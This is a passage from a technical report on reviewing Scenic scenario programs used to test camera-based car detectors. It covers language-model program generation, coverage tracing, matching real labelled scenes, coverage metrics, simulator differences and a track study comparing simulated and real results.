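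Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Chat2Scenic*. Their system had to turn 123 descriptions into programs for CARLA. The descriptions came from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA driving competition. For each scenario that ran, a human evaluator checked each layer, such as the road, the traffic lights, the moving objects and the weather, against the description. They also tested two earlier methods with the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

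| Method | Programs that ran | Average match among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 36.7% |
| NL2Scenic | 16.3% | 66.8% |

ChatScene's programs ran nearly twice as often as NL2Scenic's but matched their descriptions much less closely, so the share of programs that run is a poor guide to how many are right. However, NL2Scenic's score comes from only 20 programs, which may have been written for the easier descriptions. Chat2Scenic scored 96 per cent for weather and time of day and 91 per cent for roads, but only 58 per cent for moving objects, which are the focus of most traffic scenario tests.

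Gao and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall accuracy of 58.2 per cent for Chat2Scenic. This figure is not the share of descriptions that led to a correct program, because if every program got one layer in four wrong, the average match would be 75 per cent but no program would be correct. The layers also don't cover probabilities, so a program could get full marks with the wrong probability of rain.

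Safa and colleagues report much higher figures for an easier task. GPT-4o mini read crash reports from an American government database, including the sketches, and filled in a structured form with entries such as "cloudy" and "opposite direction". Ordinary software then turned the form into a Scenic program. In 50 cases, Safa and colleagues compared the form with one that a person had filled in. The weather and road entries were 100 per cent correct, the traffic rules 98 per cent and the road users 97 per cent. (The abstract gives the last two figures the other way round, another reason not to rely on a summary.)

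These percentages measure how well the model read the report. The form contains no distances or speeds, so the software adds them when it writes the program. If the report doesn't give a speed, the software assumes 10 metres per second. If the report doesn't give the other vehicle's direction, the software has it come from the opposite direction, because that is the most dangerous case. A reviewer who sees an oncoming car in the program can't tell whether its direction came from the crash report. Chat2Scenic also fills gaps, setting the program at noon under a clear sky if the description doesn't mention the weather. The list of variables should record which values came from the source and which the software supplied.

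Safa and colleagues also checked the finished scenarios. They generated 2,000 variations of each one and picked 20 representative samples, which two people compared with the original reports. For one straight road and one junction, more than 80 per cent of the ratings were "match", the highest of four grades. This is better evidence about the programs themselves, but 20 samples can easily miss a fault. Even if the samples had been chosen at random, a fault that affects 5 per cent of variations would be absent from all 20 about 36 per cent of the time.

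In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 27 programs about near-accidents from collision reports on self-driving cars in California. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor manual corrections. Most followed Scenic's syntax closely. The remaining errors mainly involved complicated spatial relations and behaviours, which fits Chat2Scenic's low score for moving objects. A reviewer with limited time should check these relations and behaviours first.

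Chang and colleagues used a conventional generator, not a language model, to write the programs for the 200 everyday scenarios in their benchmark. The user fills in a form with options such as "ahead of" and "left turn", and the generator writes the program. The generator may contain mistakes too, but it makes the same mistake every time, so a reviewer who finds one can correct it for every program at once. However, the form has only a few options, and none of them describes, for instance, a car at an angle to its lane.

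Newer language models will probably write more programs that run. This could make the review more important, because a program that runs but has the wrong meaning produces no error to alert the author.

### Can engineers and regulators read these programs?

There appears to be no published study of whether engineers, safety assessors or regulators understand Scenic programs correctly, for example whether a regulator would notice that `facing roadDirection` cancels the 30 degrees. Fremont and colleagues designed the language to be readable, but their experiments test neural networks and driving software rather than readers' understanding. Ito and Azumi prefer Scenic to OpenSCENARIO, but this is the opinion of two researchers who use it. Safa and colleagues write that the knowledge needed to write Scenic programs is a barrier.

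A simple experiment could test whether people can tell which scenes a program can generate. The experimenter would show them the program and 20 pictures, half of them showing scenes that it can generate, and ask them to pick those out. Someone who guesses has only a 2 per cent chance of classifying 15 or more pictures correctly. The other half should include scenes that differ from what the program allows in just one respect, such as the angle of a car, because a supplier and a customer are likely to disagree about those.

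Until someone runs such a study, it is safer to assume that some people who approve a requirement will misread its program. They can still approve the list of variables, the pictures and the histograms, as long as the requirement includes these and names the program version that produced them.

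## Checking that the program covers what matters

A program can mean exactly what its author intended and still leave out something that matters on the road. After the author has corrected the angle of the stopped car, the program still has these gaps:

- The customer's ODD includes night driving, but the program generates only noon and sunset. Night is a *missing condition*.
- The program can put the camera car on a sharp bend, and it can place a stopped car 50 metres ahead, but it cannot do both in one scene. This is a *missing combination*.
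- Nobody has mentioned hazard lights, which drivers usually switch on when they break down. They are a *missing variable*.

More testing won't reveal gaps in the program's coverage, because every test scene comes from the program. To find them, a reviewer has to compare the program with something outside it, such as a list of conditions or pictures of real roads.

### Tracing conditions to lines of code

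*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a way to link an ODD to the images that engineers use to train and test a network. An engineer describes the ODD in plain language, splits it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and lists the scenarios that these dimensions allow. The engineer then assigns each image to a scenario, adds images where a scenario has too few, and removes images that are not needed for any scenario. The method is a doctoral proposal, which Rabe has not yet tried on the public driving datasets he names.

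The same tracing works for a program. The reviewer takes each attribute of the ODD and each hazard from the safety analysis, and writes down the lines that generate it:

| Condition or hazard | Program lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | `rain`, `time` | Generated |
| Night | `time` | Missing, because the only values are noon and sunset |
| Broken-down lorry | `blueprint` | Missing, because all three models are cars |
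| Camera facing a low sun | `time`, `lane` | Generated only if a lane on the map faces the setting sun |
| Stopped car on a bend | `offset by`, `require` | Partly missing |

The last row takes some geometry to explain. The program measures the gap straight ahead of the camera car, then requires the centre of the stopped car to be in the same lane. On a bend of radius *R*, the lane curves about *g*²/2*R* away from that straight line at a gap of *g*. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the program can make up for at most 3.25 metres of this, 1.75 from half the lane's width and 1.5 from the sideways offset. It therefore cannot place a car 50 metres ahead on a bend with a radius below about 385 metres, or 30 metres ahead on one below about 140 metres. The author could fix this by using Scenic's `following` specifier to measure the gap along the road.

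Tracing each line of code back to the list is also useful, because every line should serve some item on it. The line in the previous section that removed distant cars in hard rain at sunset serves none, so this check would lead a reviewer to question it.

### Testing whether a real scene belongs

Tracing relies on the reviewer to notice how lines interact, as they do on the bend. A *membership test* checks whether a scene lies in the program's support, one scene at a time. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) automates this test for still scenes.

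Their algorithm works on a picture's *label*, a record that lists the objects in the picture and the features of each, such as its position, heading and type. The support of a program is then the set of labels that it can generate with a probability density above zero. This definition alone would reject too many pictures, so Kim and colleagues relax it. They compare only the features that the program and the label share, and they let the picture contain extra objects. A label *l* matches a program if the support contains some *l*′ and there is a matching *C*, which pairs each object in *l*′ with a different object in *l*, such that

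*s*′(*o*, *f*) = *s*(*C*(*o*), *f*) for every object *o* in *l*′ and every shared feature *f*

Here *s*(*o*, *f*) is the value that label *l* gives for feature *f* of object *o*, and *s*′ does the same for *l*′. For the stopped-car program, the algorithm would proceed as follows:

1. It picks an object in the picture to play the part of the stopped car.
2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. The camera car's position comes first, then its heading, then the position and heading of the stopped car.
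3. It translates the first feature into a formula and asks a solver whether any random values could produce the recorded value. When it reaches the stopped car's position, for example, the solver looks for a `gap` between 10 and 50 and a `side` between −1.5 and 1.5 that put the car where the label has it.
4. If such values exist, it replaces the feature with its recorded value and moves on to the next. If not, it returns to step 1 and tries another object.
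5. Once every feature has passed, it checks the `require` lines.

Kim and colleagues first considered a single formula for the whole program, but it quickly grew too large to solve. Checking one feature at a time keeps the formulas small, except that features that depend on the same hidden random value have to go into one formula. In the `wiggle` program, two cars share an angle, so the solver has to find one angle consistent with both headings.

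A real picture would almost certainly fail to match the stopped-car program at the first feature, because the program puts the camera car exactly on the centre line of its lane and no driver stays exactly there. Kim and colleagues suggest changing the program to allow for noise in the labels, but a car 30 centimetres off centre is a normal condition that the program leaves out. The program should let the camera car's position and heading vary a little.

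Two other lines need changes before the algorithm can use them. Town04 is an invented place, so the tester has to load a map of the road in the picture instead. The result then doesn't show whether Town04 has similar roads. The last line, `require lead.position in lane`, refers to a randomly chosen lane that no label records, and the algorithm does not support such constraints. The author would have to refer to the camera car's lane, which follows from the car's recorded position.

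Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 pictures from nuScenes, a set of labelled recordings from real drives, and compared it with three people who searched the same pictures for five scenarios. The algorithm found all 49 matches on which the three people agreed, and 20 more. Twelve of these were correct matches the people had missed, including two in which the camera car was driving against the traffic. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the labels, such as a pedestrian who was labelled as being in a junction but was on the pavement beside it.

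The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, so the five together must have taken more than an hour, about as long as one person needed. But it can run unattended, and Kim and colleagues prove that its answers are correct if the labels and the solver are correct. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects when it has to work out which labelled object corresponds to which object in the program.

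### Matching behaviour over time

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to recordings. The label also gives each object's behaviour at every time step, such as "follow lane" or "turn left". If the software that classifies behaviour gives an uncertain result, the label can list several possibilities.

The extended algorithm checks the opening scene as before. It then translates each behaviour in the program into a *state machine*, a diagram of states with conditions for moving between them. Suppose a driver changes lane at a random distance between 1 and 15 metres from a stopped car. At 20 metres, the driver must still be following the lane. At 10 metres, the driver could be following the lane or changing lane, so the algorithm keeps both states and then deletes any that are inconsistent with the recording. If an object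 has no states left, the recording does not match the program.

The user also chooses how long the match must last, because many recordings match a program for a single moment. The method doesn't allow behaviours to store values in variables, so it cannot handle Scenic's example of a driver behaviour that samples a braking distance once and stores it.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 20 nuScenes videos, five for each of four scenarios:

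| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| State machines | 80% | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 41.19 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 | 45% | 6.33 seconds |

The difference in speed is convincing, although the algorithm worked from prepared labels while the models processed the videos themselves. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. With 20 videos, 80 per cent is 16 correct answers and 60 per cent is 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' answers also counted only if they identified the right objects. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

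The algorithm's own mistakes again came from the labels. In one case, a car turning left appeared to switch to a right turn. Running time grew roughly in proportion to recording length, but a search with eight objects, which can be matched in 40,320 ways, hit the 10-second limit.

### Crashes, field logs and attacks as probes

A reviewer can test whether the program could have generated a given recorded event. Field logs are the easiest to use because many already have labels. Crash reports are usually in words, so the reviewer has to enter the features that the report gives and leave the others unspecified. For example, if a car hit a stationary van at night and the program can't generate night scenes or vans, the test fails on both the time of day and the type of vehicle, and each failure points to a missing condition.

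Some probes fail because the program correctly excludes scenes outside the ODD, which may include a car stopped in deep floodwater. If every feature passes on its own but the scene as a whole fails, the program is missing a combination of those features.

Published attacks can reveal a difference between the threat assumption and the program. The assumption allows posters with any printed pattern, but the program lists only `p01`, `p02` and `p03`, so the tests leave out a newly published pattern until somebody adds it to the program.

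Matching real pictures can also show whether a failure found in simulation persists in real data, and both papers designed their algorithms for this purpose. In the earlier example, a detector misses distant simulated cars in hard rain at sunset. The tester writes a program for just those conditions, searches a collection of real pictures for matches, and runs the detector on them. If it finds most of the cars, the simulator's rain may be at fault. This is much cheaper than rebuilding the scene on a test track. But the search requires labels that record the weather, and the nuScenes labels that Kim and colleagues used give only position, heading and type. Neither paper reports running a detector on the matched pictures.

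Sometimes no picture matches the scenario. In the 2021 experiment, neither the people nor the algorithm found a picture of a car cutting in from the right. A team can use a result like this to decide which scenes to record next.

### What 300 matching scenes show

Suppose the customer's vehicles record 300 encounters with stopped cars, and a membership test places all of them in the program's support. If the encounters are independent, the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on the fraction *q* of such encounters that lies outside the support:

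*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

None of the 300 encounters fell outside the program, so at most about 1 per cent of real exposure lies outside it. If one encounter had fallen outside, the limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

One per cent is twice the 0.5 per cent miss rate that this requirement permits. If the detector met that limit exactly inside the support and missed every car outside it, the true miss rate could be about 1.5 per cent. Reducing the share outside to 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 matching scenes.

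The scenes also have to be independent and come from the roads and seasons the customer will drive in. A camera that records ten pictures a second produces 300 in half a minute, but they all show one encounter. If the author widens the program to admit a scene that failed, the next calculation needs new scenes. Even then, the sample only approximates the customer's driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons between test suites and road data for treating the data as an accurate picture of operating conditions.

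An author can pass the test too easily by making the program's support very wide, for instance by adding `mutate` to the stopped car. The 2021 algorithm accepts any value, however unlikely, for a quantity that the program draws from a bell curve. A reviewer should therefore check how often the program produces scenes like the real ones, as well as whether it can produce them.

The 1 per cent limit does not cover variables missing from the labels. If the labels have no entry for hazard lights, all 300 scenes can match even if every car in them had its hazard lights flashing and the simulator never shows flashing lights. The same is true of weather if the labels give only positions, headings and types.

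The limit also does not cover future attacks. If none of the 300 cars carried a poster, that shows only that posters were probably rare while the vehicles were recording.

### Looking for variables nobody listed

Hazard analysis starts with what could go wrong and works back to possible causes. A detector could miss the stopped car, find it too late or report it in the wrong lane. An analyst looking for causes of a wrong-lane report might think of reflections on a wet road, which a list of weather types would not suggest. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues used hazard analysis in a warehouse study, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025), and found that doorways were critical for a self-driving vehicle. They made passing through a door one of the four factors in their tests.

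Two people who list variables separately can also estimate how many they have both overlooked. Suppose one lists 20 variables, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 20, or 60 per cent. If that person also found 60 per cent of all the relevant variables, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. Together they have listed 23, so about two are missing. This estimate is usually too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

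Organisations can pool their lists on a larger scale. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that connects separate scenario databases through a common interface. A reviewer could search several databases for conditions the program lacks, though the databases are only partly independent if their owners all took their categories from the same standard.

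Experiments can then show which of the candidate variables matter. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the American standards institute NIST drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in the CARLA simulator. They tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. Among the weather variables, fog density and sun height had the largest effect on the five object detectors tested.

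Obstruction also reduced the detectors' confidence. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, their average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres. It exceeded the required 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres from the sign. `stopped_car.scenic` never places anything between the camera and the stopped car, so a partly hidden car is a strong candidate to add.

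Vassilev and colleagues use disagreement among the detectors as one sign of sensitivity, but this measure can mislead. In one test with an altered sign, the detectors' average confidence dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, while they agreed more closely. Ranking variables only by disagreement would make this shared failure look like stable performance, so the program's author should also rank them by missed detections.

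Varying one quantity at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes *global sensitivity analysis*, which varies all the uncertain inputs over their whole distributions and can measure how they interact. In the paper's example, higher vehicle speed went with shorter detection distances for all three sensor channels. The stopped-car program keeps both cars stationary, so it cannot show the effect of speed.

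A ranking may also apply to only one detector. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on real road pictures with 4,201 combinations of artificial fog, darkness, rain and snow. They required an F1 score, which falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms, of at least 0.65. The three detectors met this requirement in 3,007, 2,266 and 489 combinations. The best detector in clear weather was the only one to score below 0.65 in one mixture of medium fog and maximum darkness.

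When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict where another would meet the requirement, their predictions were wrong 34.50 per cent of the time, compared with 0.95 per cent when they used the detector's own results. A supplier that replaces its detector should therefore repeat the experiment before leaving out a variable that seemed harmless. This need not take many tests. Li and colleagues could map a detector's limits with about 70 tests on average, instead of all 729 combinations of three weather variables, by choosing each test according to the results so far.

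These experiments cannot rank a variable that nobody varied, but a mismatch between simulation and reality can suggest that one is missing. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 per cent of simulated cars but 5 of 100 real cars in matching scenes. If the real miss rate were also 0.5 per cent, five or more misses would occur in only about one in 6,000 such samples. The cause could be the simulator's images, wrong weights or a missing variable, and looking at the five pictures may show which.

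### What full coverage would mean

A coverage score reduces this kind of review to a percentage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes several scores for scenarios that engineers extract from driving data. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) scores patterns of vehicles. Proma and colleagues use a *situation coverage grid*, which lists every combination of a few factors.

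| Score | What 100 per cent means | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tags (de Gelder and colleagues) | Every tag occurs at least *n* times in every scenario category | Conditions without a tag, and combinations of tags |
| Time (de Gelder and colleagues) | Every recorded moment belongs to a scenario | Detail, if the categories are broad |
| Road users (de Gelder and colleagues) | Every relevant road user takes part in a scenario | What they did at other times |
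| Graph patterns (Mühlenstädt and Bause) | Every road user belongs to a listed pattern | Weather, light and anything else outside the graph |
| Situation grid (Proma and colleagues) | Every combination of the chosen factors has had a test | Factors outside the grid |

The tag score, for example, is the average of min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / *n* over all pairs of tags and categories, where *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* that have tag *L*. Scenarios beyond the first *n* for a pair do not raise the score, so extra examples of a common pair cannot make up for missing examples of a rare one.

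De Gelder and colleagues applied their scores to recordings from German motorways, using 10 categories (such as a car cutting in) and 18 tags. The tag score was 100 per cent for *n* = 10 but lower for *n* = 100. All 18 tags describe vehicles, their positions and their movements, so the score does not depend on whether the recordings include rain.

About 75 per cent of recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise this to 100 per cent, which is reasonable because the original categories left out an empty road. But de Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would also give 100 per cent, and so could software that wrongly detects scenarios everywhere.

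Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose lines are relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". They then search the graphs for 18 patterns drawn up by hand. These patterns covered 62 per cent of the road users in 17,000 real scenes from American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA.

Comparing real and simulated scenes is more useful than the overall score, because it shows what to add. A vehicle pulled out of a lane at a junction in 8.2 per cent of real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of simulated ones. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2 per cent of real scenes and 1.8 per cent of simulated ones. A reviewer could compare field logs with a scenario program's output in the same way to find conditions and combinations that the program can generate but rarely does.

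Proma and colleagues' grid has 16 situations, made by combining four yes-or-no factors: whether the warehouse vehicle is passing through a door, whether it is near an obstacle, whether it is near a person, and whether it is near another vehicle. For their example, they assumed that the four situations with both a door and an obstacle had not occurred in testing, and dropped them. Coverage would then be 100 per cent of the remaining 12 situations, but 75 per cent of the original 16. They acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous situations. A reviewer should keep untested situations in the total unless somebody has shown that they are impossible.

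### Coverage depends on the list

All these scores share the weakness that somebody has to choose what to count. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) objects that tags depend on expert knowledge and cannot reveal a scenario the experts didn't foresee. An ODD is also a list that somebody chose. De Gelder and colleagues leave open how to measure whether it includes all the conditions a vehicle will meet in use.

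One partial answer is to assume that an undiscovered category occurs with a certain frequency and calculate how many scenarios a team must record to be fairly sure of seeing it, a method the 2025 paper attributes to Hauer and colleagues. For a category that makes up 1 per cent of scenarios, 299 are enough at 95 per cent confidence. To be equally sure of seeing all of ten such categories, 528 are enough. But the calculation assumes that somebody would recognise a new category. Software that records only positions would classify a car with flashing hazard lights as a "stopped car".

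Mühlenstädt and Bause also try a method that needs no list of patterns. They train a neural network to turn each graph into a point, so that similar scenes lie close together, and look for areas with real scenes but no simulated ones. This can reveal an arrangement of vehicles that nobody has named. The network still uses only what the graph contains, such as each road user's type and speed, so this method would also miss hazard lights.

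People who look at the original pictures are not restricted in this way. The reviewer could give the 300 field pictures, without their labels, to someone who hasn't read the program and ask them to list everything on or around each stopped car. That person would soon list hazard lights, and might list an open boot or a driver standing at the roadside. The reviewer can then check each item against the program. If 300 independent pictures show nothing that is missing from the program, the same 1 per cent limit applies to anything this person would have noticed. It does not apply to things that people overlook but a detector might react to, or to an attack that nobody has yet tried.

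## Checking the program against real vehicles and roads

A program can cover every condition on a reviewer's list and still test the detector on images that no real camera would produce. `stopped_car.scenic` sets the cars' positions and the type of weather, but the simulator determines how both look.

### What the program leaves to the simulator

According to Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators*, a generated scene consists of objects, their properties and the values of the global parameters. The simulator has to supply the rest, including the look of paint and wet tarmac, the noise in the camera and the grip of the tyres. If *r*(*s*) is the image that a simulator renders from scene *s*, the stopped-car property is really

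φ(*s*): IoU(*r*(*s*)) ≥ 0.5

The test images are all the images *r*(*s*) that the simulator renders from scenes *s* in the program's support. Switching to another simulator changes every image but leaves the support the same.

Switching simulators can change whether a detector meets the requirement. Suppose one simulator draws hard rain with streaks and reflections, and the detector misses 4 per cent of cars in those images and 0.3 per cent in all others. Hard rain has a probability of 0.1, so the detector misses 0.67 per cent overall and fails. If a second simulator only darkens the sky for hard rain, the detector might miss 0.3 per cent throughout and pass. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* describes a general driving library whose programs run in more than one simulator, so such a switch can easily happen.

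A simulator's "rain" parameter may also leave out some effects of real rain. According to Scenic's documentation for an early version of its CARLA library, rainfall and puddles affect only the camera, and wind has no effect on how a car drives. That is enough for the stopped-car test, which needs one camera image per scene, but it would mislead anyone testing emergency braking. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 29 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. If rain changes only the camera image, the simulated car stops in about 16 metres in both conditions.

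The background comes from the simulator too. When a program names a CARLA map, Scenic loads the map's buildings and trees, according to CARLA's tutorial. Scenic's documentation says that if `carla_map` is `None`, CARLA tries to build a world from the road file instead. The lanes and car positions stay the same, but the buildings and trees probably disappear, which could make the stopped car easier to find.

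An author can move some of these choices into the program. Fremont and colleagues have used Scenic to specify distributions over physical parameters such as mass, and a program could also specify one for camera noise if the simulator accepts a value for it. The requirement has to fix the remaining choices by naming the simulator and its version.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, by Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), shows how much test results can differ between simulators. They ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators, and the car stayed in its lane in one but left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47 per cent of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70 per cent.

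Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure that recurs in all three simulators as a real defect in the driving system. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but the simulators could share a flaw, such as roads that are too clean. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that agreement between simulators does not show that they agree with physical tests.

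### Whether the simulator produced the requested scene

Some newer simulators use a neural network to generate camera images from a text prompt, which gives the tester less control over what appears. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts requested, realised and valid conditions separately. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles, the run should not count towards rainy nights.

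Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator of this kind, using two driving systems, two run lengths and six prompts such as "rainy dusk". The simulator fully realised 304 of the runs (84 per cent), meaning that it produced a complete record of the system driving in the generated world, and partly realised the other 56. The researchers did not independently check whether the pictures showed the requested rain, so the share of runs that matched their prompts may be lower.

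The incomplete runs clustered in certain settings. One driving system, VAD, completed 162 of its 180 runs, and the other, UniAD, completed 142. UniAD completed only 58 of its 90 longer runs, and none of those in ordinary cloudy weather. A tester who drops incomplete runs therefore compares the two systems under different conditions. The same thing happens when Scenic discards simulations that break a constraint.

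Apparent failures need checking as well. Cui and colleagues examined a separate set of 1,219 events from a traffic simulation and classified 690 as artefacts. An emergency stop at a break in the road map, for example, is not evidence of bad driving.

A tester can easily check the stopped-car program by showing someone a random sample of its images, without the weather settings, and asking them to write down the weather in each. If the answers match the settings for all 59 images in a sample, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the weather differs from the setting in at most 5 per cent of the program's images.

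### The GoMentum track study

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), is an early direct test of whether results from a Scenic program carry over to a real car. They used GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a detailed digital copy of part of it for the LGSVL simulator. They tested one scenario, in which a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on.

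The program draws three parameters uniformly from fixed ranges: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run is safe if the centre of the car always stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to failures, and two safe by a wide margin. Both unsafe cases came from the main cluster of failures, because another group, with long starting delays, was harder to reproduce with the track equipment. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform, and somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day.

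They repeated the cases for a total of 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Marginal (3 cases) | 1 | 9 |
| Safe by a wide margin (2 cases) | 0 | 5 |

On the track, 5 of 8 runs of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe (62.5 per cent), and 14 of 15 runs of the other cases were safe (93.3 per cent). The simulation was clearly informative, since chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. But with so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 24 to 91 per cent and 68 to 99.8 per cent. They may still be too narrow, because they assume independent runs and several runs repeated the same case.

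The 93.3 per cent figure is also consistent with a much higher failure rate on the track than in simulation, because 98 per cent of the simulated cases were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, about 7.8 per cent of all cases would be unsafe there, nearly four times the simulated rate. More than four fifths of the real failures would then come from cases that had passed in simulation. This estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs used marginal cases. However, the other five runs, which used clearly safe cases, could not rule out a failure rate as high as 45 per cent for such cases. The study therefore cannot be used to convert a simulated failure rate into a real one, as a 99.5 per cent requirement would need.

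Fremont and colleagues also measured how closely the car's path in simulation matched its path on the track. They simulated each of four track runs five times, using the parameters the equipment had actually achieved. They compared the paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time, with a metre and a second counting equally. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4.

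A safety guarantee could carry over from simulation to the road if the car's simulated and real positions were close enough. But if the simulated position can be wrong by 5 metres, the car has to stay at least 7.5 metres away in simulation to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track. The simulated distance was 6 metres or less in all seven chosen cases. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not yet accurate enough for such guarantees.

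The study is also limited as evidence for a camera requirement, because the software used a laser sensor to find obstacles. The researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, the software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. They attributed four others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The results are therefore almost no help in judging whether CARLA's pictures of a stopped car affect a detector as photographs would.

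### Later comparisons

Few later studies report the same kind of result. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, published since 2018. Of these, 132 compared simulated and real data directly, but only eight reported pass-or-fail or disengagement rates. (The eight do not include the GoMentum study, which they list under collision rates, so there may be a few more comparable results.)

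Most of the studies measured quantities such as detection accuracy or speed, which can help improve a simulator but don't show how often a test gives the wrong verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a simulator's images can become more realistic without changing the driving system's behaviour, while a small timing error can change a verdict near a braking threshold.

They want researchers to publish paired results and distinguish *false confidence*, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from a *false alarm*, where it fails only in simulation. The GoMentum table contains one run with false confidence and three with false alarms. False confidence is the more serious error for a safety requirement.

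Simulation can also help engineers choose physical tests. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of a car that spins from reverse into forward travel. The researchers used simulation to find the least risky conditions for a real attempt, then compared the real runs with 98 simulated ones. The real car went through the same rotation as the simulated one, but the comparison exposed a defect that the researchers could not see in either set of data alone.

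A supplier could compare real and rendered images of the stopped car, much as Yuan and Zhang did with patches, at little risk because both cars are stationary. It could park a car at measured positions, photograph it, render the same scenes and run the detector on both sets of images. Confirming the full requirement this way would take 598 photographs without a miss, the same number as in simulation, and the supplier would have to wait for hard rain at sunset. With fewer photographs, it would do better to look for conditions in which the simulator is wrong.

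The test should use the version of the detector that will run in the car. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one participant said that networks may behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for a vehicle's computer. Participants also said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate.

### Assumptions that stay outside the program

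Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the link between a result about a model and a claim about a real system:

(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ the real system satisfies the guarantee

The scenario program contains only some of these assumptions, so even ScenicProver's bounds apply to real roads only if the other assumptions also hold.

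Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, such as cars and robots. They sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds. Several of these kinds would normally stay outside `stopped_car.scenic`:

| Kind of assumption | Example for the stopped car |
|---|---|
| Model validity | The detector responds to CARLA's images as it does to photographs |
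| Starting state | Results for two stationary cars also apply when the camera car is moving |
| Sensing | The camera is clean and correctly aligned, and delivers every frame |
| Timing | The car's computer finishes each detection before the next braking decision |
| Neural network | The network in the car gives the same answers as the one in the test |
| Faults and tampering | Nobody has altered the camera or its software |
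| Tools | The map, the simulator and the interface code contain no errors that affect the result |

Of the labels that Li and colleagues assigned, 54 per cent were for assumptions about models and only 8.5 per cent were for sensing and perception combined. They suspect that many researchers take accurate sensing for granted. The survey excluded research on security, so it can't show how well researchers describe attackers. Some authors may also have left out assumptions for lack of space.

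Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on noise, delay and missing data, and testing how relaxing these limits changes the result. For example, a supplier could repeat the stopped-car test with the camera turned by one degree. If the detector still passes, the requirement can allow that much misalignment instead of assuming none.

### Monitoring assumptions on the road

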